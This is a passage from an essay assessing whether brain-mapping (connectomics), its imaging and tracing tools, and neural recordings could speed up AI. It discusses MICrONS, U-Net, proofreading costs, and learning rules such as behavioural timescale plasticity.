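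Byrnes replies that the cortex's architecture is already well known. Because the cortex repeats much the same plan throughout, a laboratory with a small grant can study one type of connection closely and learn something that applies widely, as thousands of studies have done. He thinks a whole-brain map is very unlikely to reveal anything about a column of cortex that a smaller study hasn't already measured. The history of research on the cerebellum supports his view, since anatomists described climbing fibres long before anyone could map a whole block of tissue. His argument is about what the next map would add, so it could be correct even if earlier anatomy has influenced AI.

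### The MICrONS programme

The US government, by contrast, started a programme to map a piece of cortex in order to improve machine learning. The programme was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the country's intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, the aim was to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". Researchers were to learn what representations and learning rules the brain uses and build them into software. The goals included one-shot learning, or learning a category from a single example. IARPA dedicated $100 million to the programme, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

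MICrONS is a good test of spillover because its funder wanted it and paid machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists to work together. Most connectomics projects serve medicine or basic science, so if AI companies don't use their results, that might only mean that nobody has tried.

The map covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. In 1979, Francis Crick used a wiring diagram of that much brain, together with a record of all its neurons firing, as an example of the impossible. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the teams came close to producing both. They recorded about 75,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and imaged them over six months. Software found more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses, and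 the teams matched many of the recorded neurons to cells in the map.

The map is less complete than these numbers suggest. The software traces dendrites, the branches that receive signals, very accurately. It has more trouble with the thin axons that carry signals away, and people have to correct its mistakes. Bae and colleagues report that the released data included corrected axons for 1,433 of about 84,000 individually separated neurons. One axon may need 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time worker can make 400 to 600 in a week. Developers therefore can't yet get the complete circuit of a cortical column from this map.

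The Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible* counts ten studies based on the map, from a project involving more than 150 people. The studies are mainly about neuroscience. Several sort neurons into types, and one finding is that a cell's connections can identify its type when its shape does not. Others describe which cells inhibitory neurons target or how the visual cortex combines information from different parts of a scene. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* also describes a model, based on the recordings, that predicts the neurons' activity.

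Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) asked whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Their paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, is the study closest to the programme's original purpose. They started from 148 neurons with corrected axons and 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them. They used a model trained on the recordings to predict each neuron's responses to 250 short videos, then measured similarity by correlating the predicted responses.

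Nearby neurons often respond alike and also have more chances to connect, so a simple comparison of connected and unconnected neurons would have been misleading. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's actual partners with neurons that had a dendrite within 5 micrometres of its axon but no synapse with it. For each pair, they also divided the number of synapses, N, by the length, L, over which the axon and dendrite ran that close together. Within the primary visual cortex, N/L averaged 1.12 synapses per millimetre, and it was higher for neurons with similar responses.

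This "like-to-like" pattern held within and between cortical layers, and between the primary visual cortex and higher visual areas, including for feedback connections. Similarity in what neurons respond to predicted synapses beyond what physical closeness explained, but similarity in where in the visual field they respond did not. Neurons that received synapses from the same cell also resembled one another more than the like-to-like rule for pairs would predict.

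Earlier experiments had found like-to-like connections in the mouse visual cortex, mostly within single layers of the primary area. MICrONS showed that the rule is much more general. This partly supports Byrnes's claim about small studies, since they found the pattern first and the large map confirmed and extended it. The finding about groups of partners is harder to credit to earlier work, because it depends on tracing many connections from the same cells.

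### Did MICrONS produce an AI method?

IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022) reports that in mid-2019 the programme produced the first proof of concept that a "neurally informed algorithm" could outperform the state of the art. It also reports that the research teams delivered image-recognition algorithms that handled noise better. It doesn't name the algorithms or say which existing methods they beat.

One possible candidate is a method from Baylor College of Medicine, a main contractor on the programme. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, had IARPA funding and tried to make an image classifier less sensitive to noise. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. For each pair of images, they calculated how similar the neural responses were. They then trained the classifier with a loss that had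 two parts:

L = L_task + α × L_similarity.

L_task penalises wrong labels. L_similarity penalises the network when it treats two images as more alike, or less alike, than the mouse's neurons did. The number α sets the weight of the second penalty.

At the highest noise level, the brain-trained network labelled about 50 percent of the images correctly, compared with about 20 percent for an ordinary network. Li and colleagues found that shuffled brain data and similarities taken from another artificial network also helped, but less. The raw recordings didn't give the same improvement, so the method depended on a model that first removed the noise from the neural responses.

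The network also became somewhat harder to fool with deliberate changes to the image. A specialised defence still did far better, withstanding changes more than eight times as large by one measure. If this was the method IARPA meant, it beat the state of the art only in a narrow sense.

Later work made the brain data unnecessary. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the similarities derived from the mouse correlated strongly (0.83) with how alike two images were pixel by pixel. They kept the two-part loss but replaced the neural similarity of each pair with one of three values: close to 1 if the pixels were very similar, close to −1 if they were strongly opposed, and 0 otherwise. The resulting network matched the brain-trained network's resistance to random noise and to two kinds of deliberate attack. Neither version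 helped against a third.

Neuroscience still deserves some credit, because Attias and colleagues started from the earlier method and might not have tried this loss without it. But they got the benefit from the images alone, when it had seemed to require recordings from thousands of mouse neurons. We also learn little about wiring from this case, because Li and colleagues used only recordings of neurons, not a map of their connections.

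MICrONS therefore moderately supports Byrnes's position. A well-funded attempt to turn cortical circuits into better AI produced a major scientific resource, but its best-documented contribution to AI was small and didn't use the map. The support is only moderate because few axons in the map are complete, and researchers have had little time to look for algorithms in the wiring since the main papers appeared in April 2025. However, developers have advanced AI enormously since the programme began without needing the map.

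### Can structure reveal a learning rule?

The best argument against Byrnes is that synapses carry traces of the process that made them. If researchers could infer the learning rule from those traces, AI developers could get it from a connectome, which Byrnes thinks mostly hides it.

Donald Hebb proposed the best-known candidate rule, often summarised as "neurons that fire together, wire together". In its simplest form, the weight from neuron j to neuron i changes by

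Δw_ij = η × a_i × a_j,

where a_i and a_j are the two neurons' activities. Over time, synapses between neurons that are often active together should grow. A map combined with recordings can test this, and Ding and colleagues found the predicted relationship. Across 6,608 connected pairs, neurons with more similar responses had larger synapses. They also tended to have more synapses between them.

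This result fits Hebb's rule but doesn't establish it. Many rules strengthen synapses between neurons that are active together. They differ in how precisely the timing must match, what stops a synapse from strengthening indefinitely, and whether a reward has to follow. A programmer would need these details, and a single snapshot doesn't reveal them. The like-to-like pattern might also have begun in early development, before the mouse had learned much about what it saw.

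Ding and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained artificial recurrent networks on a simple classification task, and the networks developed both the like-to-like pattern and the pattern among groups of partners, at about the same strength as in the mouse. Unless the training method happened to match the cortex's own, two different learning processes led to similar wiring, so researchers can't infer the process from the wiring alone. The result also means that AI developers may already get these patterns from ordinary training, without copying them from the cortex.

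Structure may be better at ruling out candidates. Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, works out how much each neuron contributed to an error by sending the error backwards through the network. If a matrix W holds the weights from a hidden layer to the output, then, leaving out a factor for each neuron's own response,

error_hidden = Wᵀ × error_output,

where Wᵀ is the same set of weights used in reverse. A synapse carries signals mainly one way, so a brain would need separate return connections with matching strengths. A detailed map could show whether such connections exist. If they didn't, theorists could reject the most literal version of backpropagation in that circuit. This would be useful to neuroscientists, but AI developers already have backpropagation and would only have learned that the cortex does something else.

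Synapse sizes can also show how precisely a brain stores what it learns. An axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses connect the same two neurons, so they have had almost the same history of activity. If the learning rule depends only on that history and works without error, the two should end up the same size. Any difference between them gives an upper limit on the rule's noise, because measurement errors and small differences in local activity also contribute to it.

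Turning this into a storage capacity takes one more step. Suppose that the largest synapses are R times the size of the smallest, and that two sizes must differ by a fraction d before the brain can reliably keep them apart. The number of distinguishable sizes is then roughly

n = ln(R) / ln(1 + d),

and each synapse can store about log₂(n) bits. Ding and colleagues illustrate small and large synapses with a pair whose volumes differ about 47-fold. With R at 47 and an invented value of 25 percent for d, a synapse would have about 17 distinguishable sizes and store about 4 bits. If one size had to be double the next, it would have five or six sizes and store about 2.5 bits. The more closely paired synapses match, the smaller d can be and the more each synapse can store.

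Researchers can get information about learning from dead tissue this way, which Byrnes's comparison with a weights file makes easy to overlook. For example, a training rule that always left a synapse either large or small couldn't explain a wide range of sizes with close matches within pairs. But many rules could produce the same precision. The number is also of limited use to AI developers because they have found by experiment that many models work well with eight-bit or even four-bit weights.

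Comparing several maps would reveal more. Jain and Lichtman suggest mapping animals of different ages and animals that have learned different things. Researchers published eight worm connectomes in 2021 after two years of work, whereas the first had taken about a decade. If laboratories could also map the cortex of many mice, they could train some on a task, leave others untrained, and look for consistent differences. They would still be comparing different animals, since mapping a brain destroys it, but enough maps could average out much of the variation between individuals. This seems more likely to reveal a learning rule than any other use of connectomics in the cortex. A funder worried about spillover should therefore distinguish it from a project that maps a single animal.

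### Would copying the wiring improve a network?

An AI developer could try building a network with the same connections as a brain and training it, without a theory of how the brain works. Any benefit would have to come from the architecture, so the network should be compared with one that differs only in its wiring.

Choosing that other network is hard. The easiest control is a random network with the same number of neurons and connections, but brains differ from it in simple ways. For instance, some neurons have far more connections than others, and neurons mostly connect to close neighbours. A stricter control keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but shuffles its partners. An even stricter one also preserves the distances between partners and the types of cell that connect. If the brain's wiring beats only the easiest control, a programmer could get the same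 benefit from a few summary statistics and wouldn't need the map. Both networks also need the same amount of training and computation, as the dispute over the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed.

In 2025, Ding and colleagues found that disrupting like-to-like connections in their trained recurrent networks reduced performance more than disrupting random ones, so the like-to-like pattern apparently helps the network do its task.

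This doesn't show that a developer would gain by wiring a network like-to-like from the start. The connections formed during training, and it isn't surprising that a trained network relies on some of them more than others. To test whether starting with the pattern helps, someone would have to build it into one untrained network, shuffle the connections in another, and see which learned faster or reached a better result. Even if the patterned network did better on a simple classification task, the advantage might not carry over to large models, where developers can often make up for a less suitable architecture with more data and computation.

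### What molecular labels would change

Connectomes lack some information because of the limits of current methods. Jain and Lichtman describe a move towards maps that combine wiring with molecular information. Some laboratories enlarge the tissue so that a light microscope can follow its connections, and then use coloured labels to mark particular molecules. Software can also infer some properties, such as a cell's type, from the texture and shape of structures in ordinary electron microscope images.

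Labels would make a map of the cortex more useful for finding learning rules. They could show which receptors a synapse has, and therefore which chemical signals can affect it. If a label marked synapses that had recently become stronger, the map would also show where learning had just taken place, and researchers could look for what those synapses had in common. Such a map would be less like a weights file, because it would contain evidence of the last few adjustments as well as their final result.

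Byrnes expects molecular labels, like wiring, to add more in the hypothalamus than in the cortex. Biologists already have atlases that show which genes each cell type in the mouse cortex uses, including receptor genes. In the hypothalamus, many cell groups signal with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on neurons without a direct synapse. A wiring diagram misses these signals unless it also shows which cells release the molecules and which have receptors for them.

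Much of Byrnes's case relies on research in mice. The opponent of emulation research who debated him suggested that human cortex may differ enough to give AI developers new ideas. Researchers have mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and Jain and Lichtman report that some pairs of neurons in it were much more strongly connected than anyone expected. Scientists also can't do many of the experiments on living people that they do on mice, so smaller studies are less likely to have already found everything a human wiring diagram would show. On the other hand, Byrnes suspects that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees, which would make human maps of the steering circuits more valuable too.

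The opponent also worries that a published mouse connectome would make it easier to build a partial emulation, which an AI company could then enlarge with more cortex and train. Byrnes accepts that even his preferred connectomics project might speed up AI, but considers the risk small enough to be worth taking. A map alone wouldn't be enough, because the company would also need working models of the neurons and a way for the enlarged cortex to learn. If the company trained the cortex with ordinary machine-learning methods, the mouse's wiring would be useful only if it had some advantage over the company's existing architectures.

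## Have the tools built for brain scanning helped AI?

AI developers might benefit from the tools that scientists build to map a brain, even if they learned nothing from its wiring. Some of these tools are physical, such as microscopes, knives, stains and gels. The rest is software that turns the resulting images into a map, and it accounts for nearly all the possible spillover.

### Microscopes, slices and gels

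To trace neurons and recognise their synapses, researchers want each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to cover about 10 to 20 nanometres of tissue. An ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about 250 nanometres.

Electron microscopes have more than enough resolution, but electrons don't penetrate far into tissue. Technicians therefore stain the brain with a heavy metal such as osmium, then either cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick or image the surface of a block and shave it away layer by layer. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side.

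Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians soak it in a gel that Balwit, in *Barcoding Brains*, compares to the absorbent material in nappies. When they add water, the gel swells and pulls the tissue's proteins apart evenly, so a light microscope can pick out details it would otherwise blur.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives resolutions and speeds for both methods. The scanning times below are calculated from those figures, assuming a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain 2,400 times larger. The expansion figures come from a method called LICONN.

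| | Multi-beam electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 10 nm voxels | about 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth |
| Sustained speed | 100–200 million voxels a second | about 17 million voxels a second |
| Mouse brain, one microscope | about 80 years | about 370 years |
| Human brain, one microscope | about 190,000 years | about 890,000 years |

Twenty electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years, but scanning a human brain in the same time would take about 48,000. An advanced machine costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up. LICONN's inventors used a much cheaper standard microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues think faster optics could make LICONN competitive.

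Correcting the software's mistakes by hand, which researchers call proofreading, is more expensive than imaging. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues give a looser figure for proofreading of more than $1 billion.

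*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses total budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so these budgets allow roughly $14 per mouse neuron and just over $1 per human neuron. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome.

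AI companies have no use for most of this equipment because they don't slice or stain tissue. The closest link is probably through chip factories, which use electron microscopes to look for defects, but chip makers have a strong incentive to pay for better microscopes themselves.

Storing and moving the images doesn't require much new technology either. Scanning a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits of data a second. Zanichelli and colleagues write that existing compression methods could reduce this to about 5 terabits a second. Google has reported moving up to 13,000 terabits a second within its data centres.

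### Why tracing neurons is hard

Software must group the voxels that belong to each neuron, a task called segmentation. It can make a split error, breaking one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, joining two neurons.

Even rare errors matter because axons are so long. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. If the software has a probability p of making a mistake at each image, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of tracing the whole axon correctly is

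(1 − p)^50,000.

With one mistake per 100,000 images, the chance is about 61 percent. With one per 10,000, it is less than 1 percent.

People therefore have to proofread the results. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 hours to proofread the local axon of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the mouse cortex that is especially hard to trace. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping methods, estimates that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of a project's total cost. This gives connectomics researchers a strong reason to improve image-recognition software, and AI developers might use the improvements.

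### The 2012 segmentation contest

In May 2012, ISBI, a biomedical imaging conference in Barcelona, held a contest to trace neurons automatically. Contestants received 30 labelled images of a fruit fly larva's nerve cord to train their programs on, and 30 unlabelled ones to segment. The images contained the noise and small misalignments found in real scans, according to the organisers' page on ImageJ, a site for image-analysis software.

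The winners used a deep neural network at a time when most image researchers did not. *Deep Neural Networks Segment Neuronal Membranes in Electron Microscopy Images*, by Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues, describes how the network examined a square window around each pixel and estimated the probability that that pixel was part of a cell membrane. The team drew about three million training examples from the 30 labelled images and averaged the results of four networks.

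Cireşan and colleagues had a pixel error of 0.060, slightly better than the 0.067 of a human expert who had labelled the same test images, but they considered pixel error a poor measure of segmentation. On the Rand error, which measures how well a program groups pixels into neurons, they scored 0.048, compared with 0.065 for the best rival and 0.027 for the human expert.

This was an early success for deep learning, a few months before a deep network won the much better-known ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. But the method didn't come from brain mapping. Cireşan and colleagues described their network as a generic image classifier, not tailored to the task, and ran it with graphics-chip software from their earlier work. In *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Ciresan, 2012), similar networks came close to human performance on handwritten digits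 and made half as many errors as people on traffic signs. The contest gave deep learning some useful publicity, but AI researchers would soon have noticed deep learning without it.

### U-Net

A stronger case for spillover is *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), a network that computer scientists in Freiburg tested on the same contest three years later. They wanted to fix two problems with the winning method. That method was slow because it ran its network separately for every pixel and repeated much of the work. It also forced a compromise, because a large window provided more context but made it harder to locate a membrane precisely.

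U-Net processes a large area at once. The first half of the network repeatedly halves the image's resolution while doubling the number of features at each point, producing a coarse description of the whole scene. The second half restores the resolution step by step. At each step, it receives a copy of the detailed features from the matching stage of the first half, so it can combine the overall context with exact positions.

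Ronneberger and colleagues also changed the training to help separate cells that touch. They gave each pixel x a weight that determined how much a mistake there counted:

w(x) = w_c(x) + 10 × exp(−(d₁ + d₂)² / 2σ²).

Here w_c corrects for some labels being more common than others, d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the pixel to the two nearest cells, and σ is about 5 pixels. The second term adds about 9.2 to the weight in a gap 2 pixels wide and almost nothing in a gap 20 pixels wide. Training therefore heavily penalized errors on the thin borders that were easiest to miss.

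U-Net had a Rand error of 0.0382, compared with 0.0504 for the earlier team's best submission by then. It ranked first on warping error, which counts wrong splits and merges, with 0.000353 to the earlier team's 0.000420. A few entries had lower Rand errors, but their makers had added processing steps designed for that data set. Training U-Net took ten hours on a single graphics card.

The design later became important in image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. At each step, a network typically estimates the noise at every pixel. Like a program that traces neurons, it needs both the overall scene and the fine detail. Jonathan Ho and colleagues used a modified U-Net in the 2020 paper that made diffusion models popular. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator released in 2022, also contained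 one.

U-Net's dominance didn't last. In late 2022, William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced it with a transformer and found that diffusion models didn't need U-Net's structure to work well. Many later image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, use transformers instead.

### Would AI developers have had U-Net anyway?

U-Net is the best example of software tested on brain scans that became widely used in AI, but connectomics deserves only a small share of the credit. Ronneberger and colleagues wrote that they had modified the fully convolutional network, which Jonathan Long, Evan Shelhamer and Trevor Darrell had developed for labelling ordinary photographs. That network already restored the resolution of its output and combined coarse features with fine ones. Ronneberger and colleagues added a much larger second half and a way to train on very few images.

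Other researchers were close behind. In 2015, groups working on photographs and street scenes published DeconvNet and SegNet, which also shrink an image and then restore it. They pass along only the positions of the strongest responses, while U-Net copies full sets of features across. But researchers had several reasons to try copying more, and diffusion models didn't become popular until five years later. Someone else would probably have found a good enough substitute in that time, so connectomics probably didn't make a large difference to image generation.

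The Freiburg group also tested U-Net on two sets of light-microscope images of cells, unrelated to brain wiring, and it won by larger margins there. On one set, its outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 77.5 percent, compared with 46 percent for the runner-up. Demand from medicine and cell biology would probably have led to U-Net or something like it even if nobody had wanted a connectome.

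Methods more specialized for tracing neurons have spread less. In 2018, Michał Januszewski and colleagues introduced the flood-filling network, which starts from one point inside a neuron and repeatedly extends the region it predicts is part of the same cell. Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the best methods for connectomics, but it has found little use in mainstream AI, where tasks such as language modeling don't involve following long, thin objects through thousands of images.

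### Does better brain imaging still improve deep learning?

Some critics of emulation research doubt that anyone can improve brain imaging without also improving deep learning. U-Net provides some support for this objection, which is reasonable in general because a method that solves a hard image-recognition problem may also work on other problems.

The objection was stronger in 2012, when a small academic contest could attract leading deep-learning researchers and a design trained on one graphics card could influence the field. AI companies now spend far more on their own research. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related areas are included. This group could still produce the next widely useful design, but that is much less likely than it was in 2012.

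Methods now mostly move from AI to connectomics. Jain and Lichtman credit deep learning with making automated tracing accurate enough to use. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) likewise attributes the reconstruction of millimetre-scale volumes to recent advances in machine learning, though people still have to remove the remaining errors.

*Probe-EM* (2026) presents a system that helps people trace selected neurons. The system reduced manual proofreading time by 33.4 percent. It uses NeuroSAM 2, which appears to be adapted from SAM 2, Meta's general-purpose model for picking out objects in images and video. If so, the connectomics researchers got the most expensive part of their system from an AI company that had built it for other reasons.

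Connectomics researchers still develop methods of their own. PATHFINDER (Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) generates many possible ways of joining neuron fragments, and a second model judges whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. It reportedly let people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in a given time. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others still need to confirm the result and test it on different kinds of data. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) automated another part of the work and identified about 200,000 merges they considered accurate enough to accept without a human check.

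Both systems could save connectomics a great deal of money, but AI companies would probably find little in them to use. The systems add knowledge of what neurons look like to a strategy AI developers already used, which is to produce many candidates and have another model choose among them.

Progress in connectomics might also depend less on software in the future. E11 Bio is developing protein barcodes, in which harmless viruses make each neuron produce a random combination of molecular tags. If a slice is missing or an axon becomes too thin to follow, matching tags on either side of the gap show that the pieces belong together. Balwit reports more than 100,000 possible combinations. About 700 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each combination, but most of them would be far enough apart to distinguish by position. The main obstacle is biological. Zanichelli and colleagues write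 that a leading virus for delivering the barcodes reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells when injected into the blood.

A more serious version of the objection is that better tools would produce data that could help AI. If proofreading became 84 times faster, laboratories could afford to compare trained and untrained mice, which might reveal a learning rule. If it did, the tracing software would have sped up AI indirectly, even if no AI company used it.

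## How much could recordings of neural activity speed up AI?

Neural recording follows living neurons over time. It can show which cells respond to a sight or sound, how activity spreads between groups of cells, and how the same cells behave before and after an animal learns something. Comparing the wiring of trained and untrained mice is an indirect way to look for a learning rule, because mapping a brain destroys it and shows its wiring at only one moment.

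As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, emulation researchers need recordings to set the firing properties and synaptic strengths that a map doesn't determine, and to test the finished model.

AI developers could use recordings in two ways. Neuroscientists might find a learning rule in them that a programmer can implement, or a developer might train an artificial network on the recordings without anyone understanding what the neurons are doing.

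### What researchers can record today

The largest recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium enters them, as it does when they fire, and film the glow through a microscope. The method can follow about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but usually at only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to detect every spike. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond, but they detect only the cells close to them, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. Voltage imaging may eventually offer both scale and precise timing. It has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish, though only for short periods.

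Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes the best coverage so far in each of the main species:

| Animal | Neurons in the whole animal or brain | Neurons recorded at once | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | about 150 | 10 or fewer |
| Young zebrafish | about 100,000 | 70–80% | about 1 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 1,500 | 8–12 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | up to 1 million | roughly 6–10 |
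| Human | about 86 billion | about 300–1,200 | none (implanted electrodes) |

Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. Sessions last minutes or hours, and researchers often have to hold the animal's head still. They can track only a few of the hundreds of chemical signals that affect neurons. Recording capacity, measured as neurons multiplied by speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Even so, Schons thinks good recordings of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if ever.

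A recording alone also can't show what causes what. If two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can find out with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues want much more of this work, because many different models often fit passive recordings equally well.

### From a mouse on a treadmill to a memory algorithm

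The best example of a recording that led to an algorithm comes from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Many neurons in its CA1 area are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2017, neuroscientists reported how a neuron can become a place cell. They had mice run laps on a treadmill and measured the voltage inside single CA1 neurons that did not yet respond to any location.

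Occasionally a neuron had a plateau potential, a long surge of voltage in the branches that receive its inputs. In other neurons, the experimenters caused one by injecting current. After a few laps with a plateau, and sometimes after only one, the neuron fired on later laps near the part of the track where the plateau had occurred.

The neuron's new response began almost four seconds before the point where the plateau had occurred, along a stretch where the neuron had been nearly silent. Hebb's rule didn't predict which inputs would grow stronger, because in its usual form it requires the input and the neuron's own firing to fall within tens of milliseconds of each other.

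The experimenters checked this timing against the mice's running speed. A mouse covers more track in four seconds when it runs fast, so a rule that reaches back several seconds should give faster runners wider response areas, and the experimenters found that faster runners did have wider ones. In slices of brain tissue, pairing an input with a simultaneous plateau five times roughly tripled the strength of the connection. The effect was still measurable when the input came more than three seconds before the plateau. The researchers named the process behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

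Later work made the rule easier to program. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* showed that a plateau strengthens weak synapses but weakens those that are already strong. In *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model*, Li and Roxin (2023) reduced a detailed model of the process to a formula for how much a synapse changes after one trial.

Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, simplified it further by allowing each synaptic weight w to be only 0 or 1. A plateau opens a ten-second window, from six seconds before it starts to four seconds after. If an input is active in that window, then with probability one half its weight changes by

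Δw = +1 if w = 0, or −1 if w = 1.

The weights of inactive inputs stay the same. Whether the receiving neuron fires makes no difference, which is a major departure from Hebb.

Wu and Maass tested the rule in a simulation with 25,000 input neurons and 39,000 memory neurons, about a tenth of the numbers in the matching areas of a rat's brain. Each item to remember activates 0.5 percent of the inputs, or about 125. Experiments suggest that a CA1 neuron has a plateau about once every 2,000 seconds. With a ten-second window, each memory neuron has about a 0.5 percent chance of storing any given item, so about 195 of them store it.

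When a stored item appears again, it gives those neurons a much larger total input than an unfamiliar item would. A firing threshold set between the two levels lets the neurons recognise the item even when part of it is missing. In simulations with 30,000 items, each shown only once, recall worked well with up to a third of an item's active inputs removed. Performance was close to that of a classical Hopfield network, a standard model of associative memory, which needs weights with many possible values.

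Researchers took eight years to get from recordings of the voltage inside a mouse's neurons to a rule that fits on one line. Anyone could have followed the work in published papers, and an AI company could now implement the rule without any brain data. The rule therefore rates very highly on directness.

It does less well on novelty. The network can retrieve a stored item from a fragment after a single exposure, but language models can already use a fact that appears once in their prompt, and ordinary software can search a database for the closest match to a query. Wu and Maass didn't compare their network with either. They recommend the network mainly for arrays of memristors, electronic components that store a value as resistance, because two-valued weights are much easier to build than finely graded ones. That might save energy on specialized chips, but it wouldn't give a language model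 a new ability.

The simulated network also falls short of safe, continuous learning. It stores patterns as they arrive without extracting what they have in common, and storing later patterns can undo some of the changes that stored earlier ones.

The discovery also didn't require recording many neurons. The treadmill experiments measured the voltage inside just 27. Calcium imaging of a million neurons might have shown place cells appearing but missed the voltage changes that explained why. The number of neurons recorded may therefore matter less for spillover than whether the experimenters watched learning happen and intervened in it. Emulation researchers who want better data on cause and effect will run more experiments of this kind.

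### Watching synapses change

Researchers can use a light microscope to follow the same synapse over time in a living animal, though in less detail than an electron microscope gives. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) tracked both the synapses and the activity of neurons in the upper layers of the cortex while mice learned a new behaviour.

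These neurons have apical dendrites, which extend towards the brain's surface, and basal dendrites, which spread out around the cell body. Wright and colleagues found that synapses on the two kinds of branch followed different rules. If x is a synapse's activity, n the activity of its neighbours and y the firing of the neuron itself, a simplified version is

Δw_apical ∝ x × n and Δw_basal ∝ x × y.

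Apical synapses grew stronger when they were active together with nearby synapses. Basal synapses grew stronger when they were active as the neuron fired, consistent with Hebb's rule. When the researchers blocked the neurons' firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical synapses were unaffected.

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* suggests that AI designers might use several learning rules within a single artificial neuron, as real neurons do. A programmer could write these rules into a network in an afternoon. But the rules contain no measure of whether the network is getting better at its task, which backpropagation supplies. The brain faces a version of the same difficulty, which neuroscientists call the credit assignment problem. Each synapse has only local information, yet many local changes somehow add up to improved behaviour. Wright and colleagues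 have described more accurately what happens at each synapse, but a developer would still need to know how those changes combine to improve behaviour.

No developer of a leading AI model has reported training it with behavioural timescale plasticity or with separate rules for different branches. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that backpropagation was still the standard method behind most AI. It also described a then-unpublished model that switches between backpropagation and Hebbian learning during training. Denis Turcu and Stefan Mihalas are developing the model and took the idea from two types of excitatory synapse in the MICrONS map, so even this idea came more from wiring than from recordings.

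Investors are willing to pay for more attempts. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing brain-inspired models that would use much less power than language models. The opponent of emulation research who debated Byrnes quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as wanting to collect data at several scales to find the brain's core algorithm. A company with that aim would read any new recordings of learning closely, but it can also afford to make its own, so an emulation funder's recordings would make less difference.

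### Using recordings as training data

Training on neural recordings appeals to AI developers because each example carries more information. A photograph in an ordinary training set comes with a label such as "dog". A recording adds the responses of thousands of neurons, which reflect what else the animal's brain detected in the picture and which other pictures it responded to similarly.

The mouse experiment by Li and colleagues is still one of the clearest results. It made an image classifier less sensitive to noise, although Attias and colleagues later got the same benefit from the images alone.

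Shahd Safarani and colleagues tried something similar with monkeys in 2021, training a network to classify photographs and, at the same time, to predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. The network became better at recognising distorted images, although its training included none. It was nearly as robust as a comparison network, parts of which had been trained directly on noisy images. The monkey data therefore contained something useful, but a developer could get much the same benefit by adding noise to ordinary photographs, which costs almost nothing.

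Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva further trained three existing families of speech models to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. The models then did better on a range of language tasks and relied less on the raw sound of speech when predicting brain activity. This is probably the best evidence that brain data can improve AI models outside vision. But these speech models were small by current standards, and nobody has reported a comparable gain for a leading language model, which has already learned a great deal about meaning from text.

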